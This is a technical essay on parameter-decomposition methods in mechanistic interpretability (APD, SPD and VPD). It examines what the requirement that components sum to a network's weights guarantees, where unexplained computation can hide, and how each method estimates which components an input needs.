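# Weight-sum constraints in parameter decomposition and what they leave unexplained

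## Background: splitting a network's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a neural network has learned and how its internals carry them out. The methods split a trained network's weights, the numbers set by training, into many smaller pieces that add up to the original weights. Researchers hope that each piece corresponds to one step of the network's computation, so that people can study the steps one at a time. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the first such method in January 2025, and successors followed in June 2025 and May 2026.

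### Weights, rank and ablation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each stage it produces a list of numbers, called activations, that depend on the input, using weights that are the same for every input. Most of the weights are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A weight matrix W converts a list of activations x into another list y = Wx, where each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Between matrices, the network applies simple nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text through several parallel units called attention heads. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, and their individual units are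 called neurons.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. The simplest matrix that does anything at all has rank one. It is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ, and it acts on an input as follows:

(u vᵀ) x = (v · x) u

A rank-one matrix uvᵀ maps an input x to (v · x)u, where the dot product v · x measures how much of the direction v the input contains. Interpretability researchers describe this as reading one direction and writing another. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), the input (3, 5) contains 3 units of v, so the output is (0, 6). The 5 has no effect, and every output lies on the line along u. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. A matrix of rank r needs at least r of them, but the sum can contain many more.

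Ablation means removing or shrinking some part of a network to see whether the output changes. It shows how much the network depends on that part, as distinct from what the part responds to. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on single neurons that detect French text. Ablating such a neuron raised the loss (the measure of prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, so the larger model hardly depended on its French neuron.

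### Why the built-in units disappoint

Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious parts to study because the architecture already divides the network into them. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can store or compute more things than it has dimensions or neurons, with some interference between them.

For example, suppose a network must store two quantities, A and B, both zero most of the time and never negative, in a single activation h. It can set h = A − B, so that h responds to both. The ReLU of h then gives A exactly when only A is present, and the ReLU of −h gives B exactly when only B is present. Recovery fails only when both are present at once and partly cancel. Shi and colleagues explain that as the two become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both with a share of error that approaches zero, while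 any linear readout leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained. Sparse quantities can therefore share an activation with little error, provided that the readout is nonlinear.

Larger units have problems too. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies in which representations spread across several attention heads or layers, so that no one head or layer contains a whole computation. They also point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate and complete but a poor explanation, because it is far too long and individual neurons mix unrelated jobs.

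### Decomposing activations, and the error left over

Until recently, most attempts to find better units worked on the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Training rewards close reconstruction and the use of few dictionary entries, or latents, at a time. In language models, many latents correspond to recognisable topics or bits of syntax.

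The reconstruction is never exact. If x is the true activation and x̂ the rebuilt one, the error is x − x̂, which by construction no dictionary entry describes. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error and found that it has structure. A linear map from the original activation predicted the error vector with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the autoencoder (1 would be perfect prediction). Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same stretches of text as smaller ones. When the researchers replaced the true activation with the reconstruction, both the linearly predictable part of the error and the rest damaged the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the dictionary had left out information the model was using.

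Larger dictionaries reduce the error, up to a point. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the unexplained share of the variance for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, which Shi and colleagues report as 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. The formula gives about 31% at 16,000 latents and about 22% at a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Braun and colleagues take such results to mean that some error would remain even with infinitely many latents, but the evidence doesn't establish this. As Shi and colleagues point out, the floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured, and no one has proved that it holds for every method of recovery. Even if there is no floor, the error at the sizes people train is large enough to be a problem.

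A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation rather than a state of the network. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced it in 2024 as a wide, sparsely active layer trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent takes its input from the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can use the resulting "replacement model" to graph how latents influence one another on a given prompt.

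The graph here includes error nodes, which add back whatever the transcoder failed to capture. With the attention patterns held fixed, the replacement model therefore reproduces the original exactly on the prompt under study. Shi and colleagues report that in that study's 18-layer model, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, ran through error nodes, compared with 63% when each layer had a separate transcoder.

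A small error would not show that the transcoder has captured the network's true computation either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a toy network that computes its outputs in several sequential steps. The cross-layer transcoder could reproduce those outputs with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which misrepresents how the network reached them. The usual penalties for using too many latents pushed the transcoder toward this solution.

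It is also hard to work back from activations to weights. Given one feature direction before a matrix and another after it, we can compute how strongly the matrix connects the two. Under superposition, that number also includes contributions from every other feature whose direction overlaps with either. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Olah and colleagues showed this mixing in toy models. They also found that, for one feature of a small language model, the real connections and the interference were similar in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. They labelled their report low-confidence, but the difficulty follows naturally from overlapping directions.

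### Decomposing the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts from the other end. Lee Sharkey, one of its originators, put the contrast this way in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*: the method looks at the computations, where sparse autoencoders look at their results. Lay all the weight matrices of a network end to end and they form one very long vector, θ. The proposal is to write this vector as a sum,

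θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

in which each P is a parameter component, a vector with one entry for every weight of the target model (the trained network under study). The components are not a partition of the weights into groups. A weight of 0.5 may be 0.8 in one component, −0.3 in another and zero everywhere else. This freedom allows a component to run across neurons, heads and layers.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector in parameter space implements it. Removing that vector should change the output on prompts that call for the fact and on no others.

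Countless sets of vectors add up to θ, so the sum alone does not determine which set is right. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) notes that a single matrix also has many decompositions, and that the weights alone do not show which pieces match mechanisms the model uses. The original method therefore combined three aims. *Parameter faithfulness* requires that the components add up to the target model's weights. *Minimality* requires that the network need as few components as possible on any one input. *Simplicity* requires that each component involve as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice mostly means low rank. The most recent version lists a fourth aim, *mechanistic faithfulness*, which requires that on any input the needed components give the target model's output no matter which of the others are also present.

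Three methods pursue these aims, and largely the same people developed them. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, and keeps only the few that contributed most. Each component is as large as the whole target model, so APD needs a lot of memory. It also works only within a narrow range of settings, and its gradient estimates can be unreliable.

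Those complaints come from the successor paper, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025). It replaced the full-size components with subcomponents, rank-one matrices that each lie inside a single weight matrix, and left grouping them into components to a later step. Instead of using gradient estimates, SPD learns a number from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent on each input. This number, the subcomponent's causal importance, measures how much of it must be kept. SPD then tests these numbers with random partial ablations.

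In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al.) followed SPD with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD keeps SPD's random ablations and adds a search for the most damaging ones, along with a penalty on subcomponents that many inputs need. The paper applies the method to a small but complete language model. It came from Goodfire, an interpretability company where Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, who wrote the SPD paper, now worked. Their coauthors were Oliver Clive-Griffin, Bart Bussmann, Nathan Hu, Michael Ivanitskiy and Linda Linsefors.

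Not all weight-decomposition methods require the parts to sum to the original weights. The method Cao and colleagues published in September 2026 trains the parts of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's output on real activations, and omits VPD's objectives for matching the weights and for robustness to ablation. Whether the sum constraint is worth including is therefore an open question among people who build these tools.

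### Where an unexplained part could sit

The unexplained residue of a decomposition is whatever part of the network's weights or behaviour it does not account for with few, simple, correctly identified components. For a sparse autoencoder, subtraction exposes at least some of it: x − x̂ is there for anyone to measure. When the pieces add up to the weights, the same subtraction gives zero. There are still four places where a residue could sit:

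- Missing weights. The learned components may add up to something slightly different from the target model, and the difference may do real work. VPD adds the difference back as an extra piece, the Delta component. This makes the total exact and leaves open what the extra piece does.
- A wrong choice of used components. The procedure may mark a component as unneeded on an input where the network relies on it, so that the explanation names the wrong parts.
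- Too many used components. If each input needs thousands of them, the list may be correct and still be of little use to a reader.
- Components too complex to understand. One component may bundle together many unrelated computations, or a single one that nobody can follow.

Parameter faithfulness, the requirement that the components sum to the network's weights, rules out little by itself, since two extreme decompositions satisfy it perfectly. The first, which Sharkey mentions in the AXRP interview, treats the whole network as a single component. Every input then needs only one component, but that component is as hard to understand as the original network. The second makes each individual weight its own component. Each component is then as simple as possible, a matrix with one nonzero entry, but a typical input needs an enormous number of them, and hardly any are meaningful alone.

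Does requiring the components to add up to the weights, together with the other aims, guarantee a faithful account of the network? Or does the unexplained part move into a leftover component, the choice of which components count as used, or components too numerous or complex for anyone to understand?

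## What adding up to the weights guarantees, and what it does not

Parameter faithfulness is the easiest of the aims to check, because it only requires subtracting the sum of the components from the target model's weights. APD and SPD train the difference to be small, while VPD keeps it as the Delta component.

### An approximate sum in APD and SPD

The components in APD begin as random vectors, so at first, as Sharkey pointed out on AXRP, they add up to a random vector too. Training then moves the total towards the target model's weights by means of a faithfulness loss, the mean squared difference between the two. SPD uses the same loss, which Bushnaq and colleagues write as

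L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_ij (W_ij − Σ_c U_ic V_cj)²

Here l runs over the weight matrices, i and j over the rows and columns of each matrix, and c over its rank-one subcomponents. N is the number of parameters in the target model. The loss is zero only if the subcomponents of each matrix sum to it exactly.

In practice the error in the sum stays above zero, because SPD minimises it together with terms for matching the target model's outputs under ablation and for keeping causal importances low. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that these aims can trade off against one another. Because SPD minimises the weighted total, a slightly wrong sum is acceptable if it reduces the other weighted terms by more than the error adds.

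Even a small mismatch between the summed components and the original weights can noticeably change a layer's outputs. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and every entry of the sum is 0.001 too low. The mean squared error is one in a million. If the inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the errors mostly cancel and each output is typically off by about 0.03. If all 1,000 inputs equal 1, the errors add up and each output is off by 1. The faithfulness loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the weights, not on the network's activations.

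### The Delta component in VPD

For each weight matrix W, Bushnaq and colleagues define the Delta component as

Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

and add it to the list of pieces. The subcomponents and Δ together equal W at every step of training, however badly the training is going. Δ has no trainable numbers of its own and changes only when the subcomponents change.

The subcomponents and the remainder Δ add up to W by definition, so the exact sum is no evidence that the decomposition is good. If every subcomponent were zero, Δ would equal W and the sum would still be exact, but W would not have been broken into parts.

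The real constraint is on how the network may use Δ. VPD learns the causal importance of each ordinary subcomponent but fixes that of the Delta components at 0 on every input, since the network should never need them. During training, VPD multiplies Δ by masks between 0 and 1 and penalises any resulting change in the output. If Δ held all of W, removing it would destroy the model's predictions and the penalty would be large. The penalty should therefore move useful computation out of Δ and into the subcomponents.

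SPD does not test whether its mismatch makes a difference, because it builds the ablated weights from the subcomponents alone and so always leaves the mismatch out. VPD runs the network with its mismatch, Δ, at varying strengths, which shows whether Δ makes a difference.

Δ is worth watching closely because, unlike the rank-one subcomponents, it can have any rank the matrix allows, up to 768 for a 768-by-768 matrix. It could therefore hold hundreds of independent computations. Since its causal importance is always 0, Δ adds nothing to the number of pieces that an input appears to need. The penalties on the number and frequency of used subcomponents don't apply to computation that stays in Δ.

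In theory the ablation losses keep useful computation out of Δ. Bushnaq and colleagues note that these losses are imperfect in practice, so they add a penalty on its size:

L_Delta-L2 = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_ij (Δ_ij)²

N now counts only the parameters in the decomposed matrices. The formula is otherwise the same as SPD's faithfulness loss and has the same weakness. It measures the size of Δ, but a small Δ can still affect the output. In the VPD paper's language model, leaving out the Delta components made the predictions slightly worse.

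### One matrix, many exact sums

A small matrix shows how little the sum determines. Braun and colleagues tested APD on a toy model of superposition introduced by Elhage and colleagues. The model is trained to compress several input features into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. It computes x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a constant bias. With five features and two hidden dimensions, W has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. When each input contains few features, the columns of W often form a regular polygon after training.

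Take an idealised version in which the columns are unit vectors at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees:

```
W = [ 1    0.309   -0.809   -0.809    0.309 ]
    [ 0    0.951    0.588   -0.588   -0.951 ]
```

An input containing only feature 2, at strength 1, produces the hidden vector (0.309, 0.951), which is the second column of W. We can split W in several ways.

We can split W by columns into five matrices, each with a different column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W exactly. When only feature 2 is active, the second matrix produces (0.309, 0.951) and the other four produce zero, so only one of the five matrices is needed for this input.

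Splitting W by rows gives two matrices, each with one row of W and zeros elsewhere, that also add up to W exactly. When only feature 2 is active, one matrix produces (0.309, 0) and the other (0, 0.951), so W's output requires both.

W can also be split at random into R and W − R, where R is any two-by-five matrix, because the two parts always add up to W. If the second column of R is (7, −4), then on feature 2 alone R produces (7, −4) and W − R produces (−6.691, 4.951). Both are far from the correct output, (0.309, 0.951), and they add up to it only because their errors cancel.

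| Split of W | Parts | Rank of each part | Parts that feature 2 alone needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Columns | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rows | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| R and W − R | 2 | usually 2 | 2 |

Braun and colleagues take the columns as the model's true mechanisms, and the table suggests why. Splitting by columns gives parts of the lowest possible rank and needs only one part for an input with one feature. But every row of the table has zero faithfulness loss, so the preference for columns comes entirely from minimality and simplicity.

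Which split gives the shorter description also depends on the data. If three features are present at once, the column split needs three parts, while the row split still needs two. The column split is shorter only because an input usually contains one feature or very few.

We can choose all the components but one however we like, and then obtain the last by subtracting the others from W. For example, five components with ten entries each contain 50 numbers. We can give 40 of them any value, and the requirement that the components add up to W then fixes the other ten.

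Restricting the parts to rank one leaves fewer ways to split W, but still many. For example, we can rotate the two axes of the hidden space by any angle and split W along the new axes to get another pair of rank-one matrices that add up to W. Standard matrix methods do not determine which split is right either. The singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular rank-one parts, gives no more parts than the matrix's rank. W has rank two, so this method cannot find the five columns, as Braun and colleagues observe. The two rows of W are also perpendicular and equally long, so the row split and every rotated version of it are singular value decompositions.

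Suppose VPD decomposes the same matrix W into five subcomponents that point in exactly the right directions but are each 10% too small. The Delta component is then Δ = 0.1W, a rank-two matrix that contains a tenth of every mechanism rather than a single missing one. The subcomponents and Δ still sum exactly to W, and the size penalty is only 0.005.

### A lookup table that adds up perfectly

The random split is clearly bad because every input needs both parts. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that scores very well on most measures but explains nothing.

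A decomposition could have a separate low-rank component θ_x for every datapoint x in the training set, with weights chosen so that the network, running on θ_x alone, gives exactly the target model's output on x. Each θ_x would have a causal importance of 1 on its own datapoint and 0 on all others. One more component would equal the target model's weights minus the sum of all the θ_x, and would have a causal importance of 0 everywhere.

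The components now sum to the target model's weights. Each datapoint needs one component, which gives the correct output. Even the Delta components are zero, because the leftover counts as an ordinary component. But building the table required only the target model's outputs, and the weights weren't needed until the final subtraction. The invented components therefore don't describe how the network computes, and they won't work on new data.

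If a network consists of a single matrix and turns x into y, the rank-one matrix y xᵀ / (x · x) also turns x into y. For the five-column matrix above, a datapoint with only features 2 and 3 present, both at strength 1, has the hidden vector (−0.5, 1.539). The rank-one component built from this datapoint has (−0.25, 0.77) as both its second and third columns, so it gives the correct output for the pair. When feature 2 appears alone, the component gives (−0.25, 0.77) instead of (0.309, 0.951), because its columns add up to the right output for the pair but don't match the original column for either feature.

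The leftover can be much larger than the network's own weights. Suppose each of the five features appears alone in the dataset 200 times, at different strengths. The formula then produces 200 identical copies of each column. Together they add up to 200W, so the leftover must be −199W. The components sum to W only because they include this leftover, which the decomposition labels as never needed. A rank limit would not prevent this, since we can split −199W into two rank-one pieces and label both as never needed.

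Braun and colleagues had described a coarser example in the original APD paper. Its components are expert networks, each specialised in one of the target model's tasks but unrelated to how the target model performs it. A final component makes up the difference between the sum of these networks and the target model's weights. The developers of these methods therefore knew from the start that components can add up to the weights without reflecting how the model works.

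Mechanistic faithfulness excludes both constructions. It requires the output to stay the same when any of the unneeded components are removed, wholly or partly. Without this requirement, a harmless Delta component would be indistinguishable from the leftover of a lookup table, because both are the target weights minus everything else and both have a causal importance of 0.

### What the constraint does guarantee

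Because the components sum to the target model's weights, using all of them at full strength reproduces the model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which applies SPD to transformers, gives this as a main reason for requiring the sum. The match is accurate up to the faithfulness error in APD and SPD, and exact in VPD when the Delta components are included.

The ablation tests start from the complete network and shrink the components supposedly not needed for a given input, so they depend on the components adding up to the target weights. Otherwise, the tests would start from a different network. The sum also links two of SPD's training losses, one that applies random masks to every matrix at once and one that applies them to one matrix at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the single-matrix loss is a special case of the general one, with all masks elsewhere set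 to 1, but only if the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

Matching the weights is stricter than matching the behaviour, a distinction Braun and colleagues draw in a footnote to the APD paper. Components that add up to the target weights must reproduce the target's behaviour when all of them are included. The reverse does not hold, because networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, 3 × ReLU(2x) and 1 × ReLU(6x) are equal for every x. A decomposition of the weights 6 and 1 would therefore reproduce every output of a network with weights 2 and 3, but its components would not add up to that network's weights.

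*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* also states that the sum constraint restricts the decomposition's ability to learn an alternative factorisation of the original weights. The constraint restricts alternatives with a different total, such as the rescaled network, but not other ways to divide the same total, such as into rows instead of columns.

The proviso in the APD footnote also matters because an explanation of a particular input includes only a few of the components. The sum guarantees the behaviour of the full set, but not that of any smaller selection. Braun and colleagues recognised that a few components might produce the correct output through a different computation from the target model's, so in some experiments they also trained the selected components to match some of the target's hidden activations.

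Another benefit is that parameter components use only the matrices and nonlinearities already in the network. A transcoder's wider layer, often built from different nonlinear units, can represent functions that the original layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the components as a different set of coordinates for the same weights, and note that any combination of components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have.

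This benefit comes mainly from decomposing weights at all, since components that added up to half the target weights would fit the same architecture. The benefit is also limited in VPD, which chooses masks separately for each position in a text. The ablated model can therefore use one version of a matrix on the third word and another on the fourth, whereas an ordinary transformer uses the same matrix throughout. Each version fits the architecture, but no single ordinary transformer could produce the whole run.

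Braun and colleagues also expect the weight-sum constraint to prevent feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones. Their example is a layer that applies the same linear map to every input. A transcoder can describe this map with more and more latents, each active on fewer inputs. They argue that APD should learn one component that performs the whole map, because extra components would stop the sum from matching the layer's weights.

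Suppose a layer multiplies every vector in the plane by 5, so its matrix is 5I, where I is the identity matrix. We could give each of the five directions v from the earlier example its own component, 5vvᵀ, which produces the right output for inputs along v. But the five components add up to 12.5I, which is 2.5 times the layer's matrix. If we shrink each component to 2vvᵀ, the total is correct, but an input along v now gets only two fifths of its output from its own component and the rest from the other four. A single component equal to 5I produces the right output for every input, but it has rank two instead of one.

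However, a sixth component equal to −7.5I would also repair the sum, and we could label it unneeded, as in the lookup table. The argument therefore also depends on mechanistic faithfulness. In the comments on the post *Attribution based parameter decomposition*, one of APD's developers explicitly bases the case against feature splitting on both the sum and the requirement that partial removal of inactive components leave the output unchanged. The −7.5I component fails the second requirement because restoring it alone changes the output.

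The weight-sum constraint assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by addition. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity and say that whether it holds in realistic networks is an empirical question. Existing theoretical constructions of computation in superposition satisfy it, but a commenter on the SPD post *Paper stochastic parameter decomposition* objected that circuits in superposition should add up to more than the weights, because the circuits share weights.

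The assumption that a network's mechanisms sum to its weights is stronger than the assumption that each mechanism can be disabled separately. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, and each can be disabled by some edit to the weights that leaves the other two working. It doesn't follow that each edit subtracts a fixed vector, or that the three vectors add up to the whole network. If they don't, a method that enforces the sum will still produce components with the right total, but those components won't be the mechanisms.

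### Weights outside the sum

"Adding up to the target model's weights" also has a narrower meaning than it suggests, because each method leaves some parameters undecomposed.

APD and SPD do not decompose the biases. Both treat them as one separate component that is active on every input. The biases could be included by adding them to the weight matrix as an extra column with a constant input of 1, but the developers left this for later work to keep things simple.

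In the five-feature model, a single column of the weight matrix is enough to explain the output only because of the bias. On an input with only feature 2, the full matrix produces (0.309, 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809) before the bias is added, while the second column alone produces (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The final outputs agree only because a bias of about −0.31 lowers the two values of 0.309 to zero or below, and the ReLU then sets them to zero. Braun and colleagues accordingly note that each mechanism in this model strictly consists of a column and the matching entry of the bias.

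The omission in VPD is larger. The VPD paper decomposes 24 matrices in a language model, six in each of its four layers. These contain about 28 million of the model's roughly 67 million parameters, or about 42%. The decomposition leaves out the embedding matrix, which turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a vector, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The model uses one table for both, with 768 numbers for each of 50,277 tokens, or about 39 million parameters.

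Embeddings may be easier to interpret than other weights because each row belongs to a known token, but they also take part in prediction. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running vector, the residual stream, so part of the current token's embedding can reach the unembedding unchanged and affect which token the model predicts next. The components in VPD do not describe this direct route, even when their sum is exact.

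The sum also leaves out the nonlinear functions, which have no weights to decompose. Because of these functions, the components' effects on an output generally do not add up as their weights do. For example, if one component contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, the ReLU gives 1, but applying it to each contribution separately would give 3 and 0, which sum to 3. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they have not yet explained the full computation of their language model, and that its output cannot be worked out from their graphs of influence between subcomponents without the model itself. They plan to study how subcomponents interact at the nonlinearities.

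### Whether every weight needs an explanation

Although we have so far counted anything missing from the sum as a loss, some of what a network's weights do may be a side effect of fitting too much into a limited capacity. An explanation that gave every such effect a purpose would be misleading.

The five-feature model has side effects of this kind. It uses W twice, as WᵀW, so each feature enters the hidden space through one column and is read out through all five, which gives 25 connections. Five of them connect a feature to itself, with strength 1. The other 20 connect different features, with strengths of 0.309 or −0.809. The task doesn't require these 20 connections, but they exist because five directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane. Each one arises from one column writing to the hidden space and another reading from it, so no single column contains it.

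In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic looked for the same effect in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They first trained a transcoder on its MLP layer to obtain more interpretable units. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to find the direct connection between every pair of units, such as an input token and an output token. These connections, called virtual weights, number about 331 million, over a hundred times the model's parameter count. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

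The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the fragment "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection usually has little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it, but whenever it does affect the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The example is convincing because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so it does not depend on whether the transcoder found the right units.

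Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights by *effectiveness*, which is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, and *helpfulness*, which is how much the prediction loss rises on average when they remove the weight. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, while less effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, the usual unit of this loss, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones raised the loss much more.

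This supports leaving some things unexplained, but the remaining account is still long. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, nearly half had a positive average helpfulness. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better way of scoring these weights would not help much, and that progress depends on finding better units to connect.

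The results do not carry over directly to parameter decomposition. A virtual weight is a product of several matrices, and Turner and colleagues point out that removing one does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. The weights that produce the "utions" connection also produce useful ones, so a decomposition cannot simply put interference into its own component and discard it. The researchers expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find, since those components also write to and read from a shared space. In the five-feature model, a perfect decomposition into columns still has all 20 unwanted connections.

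In theoretical models of superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output, so strictly speaking all of these circuits take part in the computation. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues still prefer to leave them out of the explanation, because the description becomes much shorter and remains accurate in almost every case that anyone would care about. They accept that such a description is only mostly faithful to the mechanism.

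There may also be weights that have no effect on real data, for instance because they read a direction in which the activations never vary. Without a Delta component, the learned components have to reproduce these weights as well, or the faithfulness loss rises. The Delta component can hold these weights instead, and a causal importance of 0 describes them correctly.

Useful weights can also end up in Δ, and its size is a poor guide to whether it contains any. If the pattern that Turner and colleagues found also holds for Delta components, a large one could be harmless and a small one could matter a great deal. The penalty on the size of Δ would then be a precaution at best. A more direct way to test whether Δ matters is to change it and see whether the output changes.

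## Choosing which components an input needs

Ablation can in principle show whether an input needs a component, but there are too many combinations of components to test them all. With 100 components, there are about 10³⁰ ways to keep some and remove the rest, not counting partial removals. All three methods therefore estimate which components an input needs. APD uses gradients, while SPD and VPD train a separate network to make the estimate.

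### Gradient attributions and top-k in APD

APD processes each input in two steps. The first gives every component a score, called its attribution. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. Braun and colleagues multiply each weight's gradient by the component's entry for that weight and add up the products, which gives a straight-line estimate of how much removing the component would change the output. For a network with d outputs, the attribution of component c on input x is the root mean square of these estimates:

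A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) P_ci )² )

Here f_o is one output, θ_i is one weight of the target model, and P_ci is the component's entry for that weight. The calculation takes only one run of the network and one gradient computation per output, however many components there are.

In the second step, APD adds up the k components with the largest attributions and runs the network again with the resulting weights. Training adjusts the chosen components to reduce the minimality loss, which is the difference between this output and the target model's. In the experiments, k is an average over a batch of inputs, so one input may get three components and another none.

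The straight-line estimate can rank components wrongly. The ReLU neuron from the previous section receives 3 from one component and −2 from another, so it outputs 1. Here the output rises one for one with the input, so the attributions are 3 and 2. But removing the first component lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing the second raises it from 1 to 3. With k = 1, APD would keep the first component and get 3. Keeping the second would give 0, which is closer to the correct output of 1.

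If the second component contributed −4 instead, the neuron would be off, so its gradient and both attributions would be zero. Yet removing the second component would raise the neuron's output to 3.

Braun and colleagues single out a similar problem in attention layers. An attention head uses the softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. When one score is far above the rest, small changes in the scores barely affect the weights. Suppose two positions have scores of 10 and 0. The first gets a weight of 0.99995. Based on the gradient, removing the component that produces its score would lower this weight by about 0.0005, but removing it would actually lower the weight to 0.5, a change about a thousand times larger.

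Errors of this kind also affect what the components become, because APD trains the components it selects. A component outside the top k gets no gradient from the minimality loss on that input, so training is unlikely to correct a mistaken omission. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give this as one likely reason APD was so hard to tune. Some components "died" during training, meaning that APD no longer selected them for any input, so Braun and colleagues started with 130 components for a toy model with 100 mechanisms.

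### What a wrong k does

Even with perfect attributions, someone has to choose k, and the choice matters a lot in the toy model with 100 mechanisms. This model uses only 50 neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 input features, and each feature is present with probability 0.01. An input therefore contains one feature on average, so k = 1 is the natural setting.

However, the number of features varies between batches. A batch of 256 inputs contains 256 features on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Setting k = 1 allows 256 components per batch, which is too few for roughly half of all batches. Braun and colleagues mostly used k = 1.28, which allows about 328. Hardly any batch contains more features than that, but a typical batch is allowed about 70 more components than it needs.

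With k = 1.28, APD spread the computation for some features over several components. Braun and colleagues detected this by testing inputs with a single feature. The error was low for every feature at the trained setting, but when they allowed only one component per input, the error became large for a substantial minority of features. APD had generally been using more components for these features.

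Training with k = 1 reduced the spreading but caused the opposite fault. More components contained the complete computation for two different features. When a batch has more features than places, a component that handles two features saves a place.

Neither fault changes the sum of the components. In the five-column matrix W from the previous section, suppose one component holds 60% of the second column and a spare component holds the other 40%. The total is still W. On an input with only feature 2, k = 2 selects both pieces, which add up to the correct (0.309, 0.951), so the minimality loss is also zero. Either piece alone gives the wrong output; the larger one gives (0.185, 0.571). If a single component instead holds both the second and third columns, the total is again W, but an input with features 2 and 3 needs one component when it should need two.

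In a toy model, researchers can work out a sensible k from how they generated the data. Nobody knows a sensible k for a language model, and it surely differs between inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues also blame a poor choice of k for the way APD divided this toy model's output matrix.

Braun and colleagues found a partial remedy in a two-layer version of the same model. When they restricted each component to rank one in each matrix, components could no longer hold two complete features, and k = 1.28 caused hardly any spreading. SPD also starts from rank-one components, and it drops k.

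### A learned importance and a penalty on it

SPD gives each subcomponent its own small network to predict its causal importance g. The network's input is v · a, the single number that the subcomponent reads from the incoming activations a. The network has one hidden layer (16 units in most of the experiments) and outputs a score, which SPD clamps between 0 and 1.

SPD tests the decomposition by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask, and the importance g sets the mask's lower limit. SPD must keep the whole subcomponent if g = 1, may remove up to 5% of it if g = 0.95, and may remove any amount, up to all of it, if g = 0. It draws random masks within these limits and penalises any change in the output.

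That test alone would teach the small networks to answer 1 every time, because then SPD never removes anything and the output never changes. SPD therefore adds a second penalty, the importance-minimality loss:

L_importance-minimality = Σ_l Σ_c |g_c^l(x)|^p

The sum runs over every subcomponent c of every weight matrix l, and p is a positive number. This loss pushes every importance towards 0, while the output test raises the importance of any subcomponent whose removal would damage the output.

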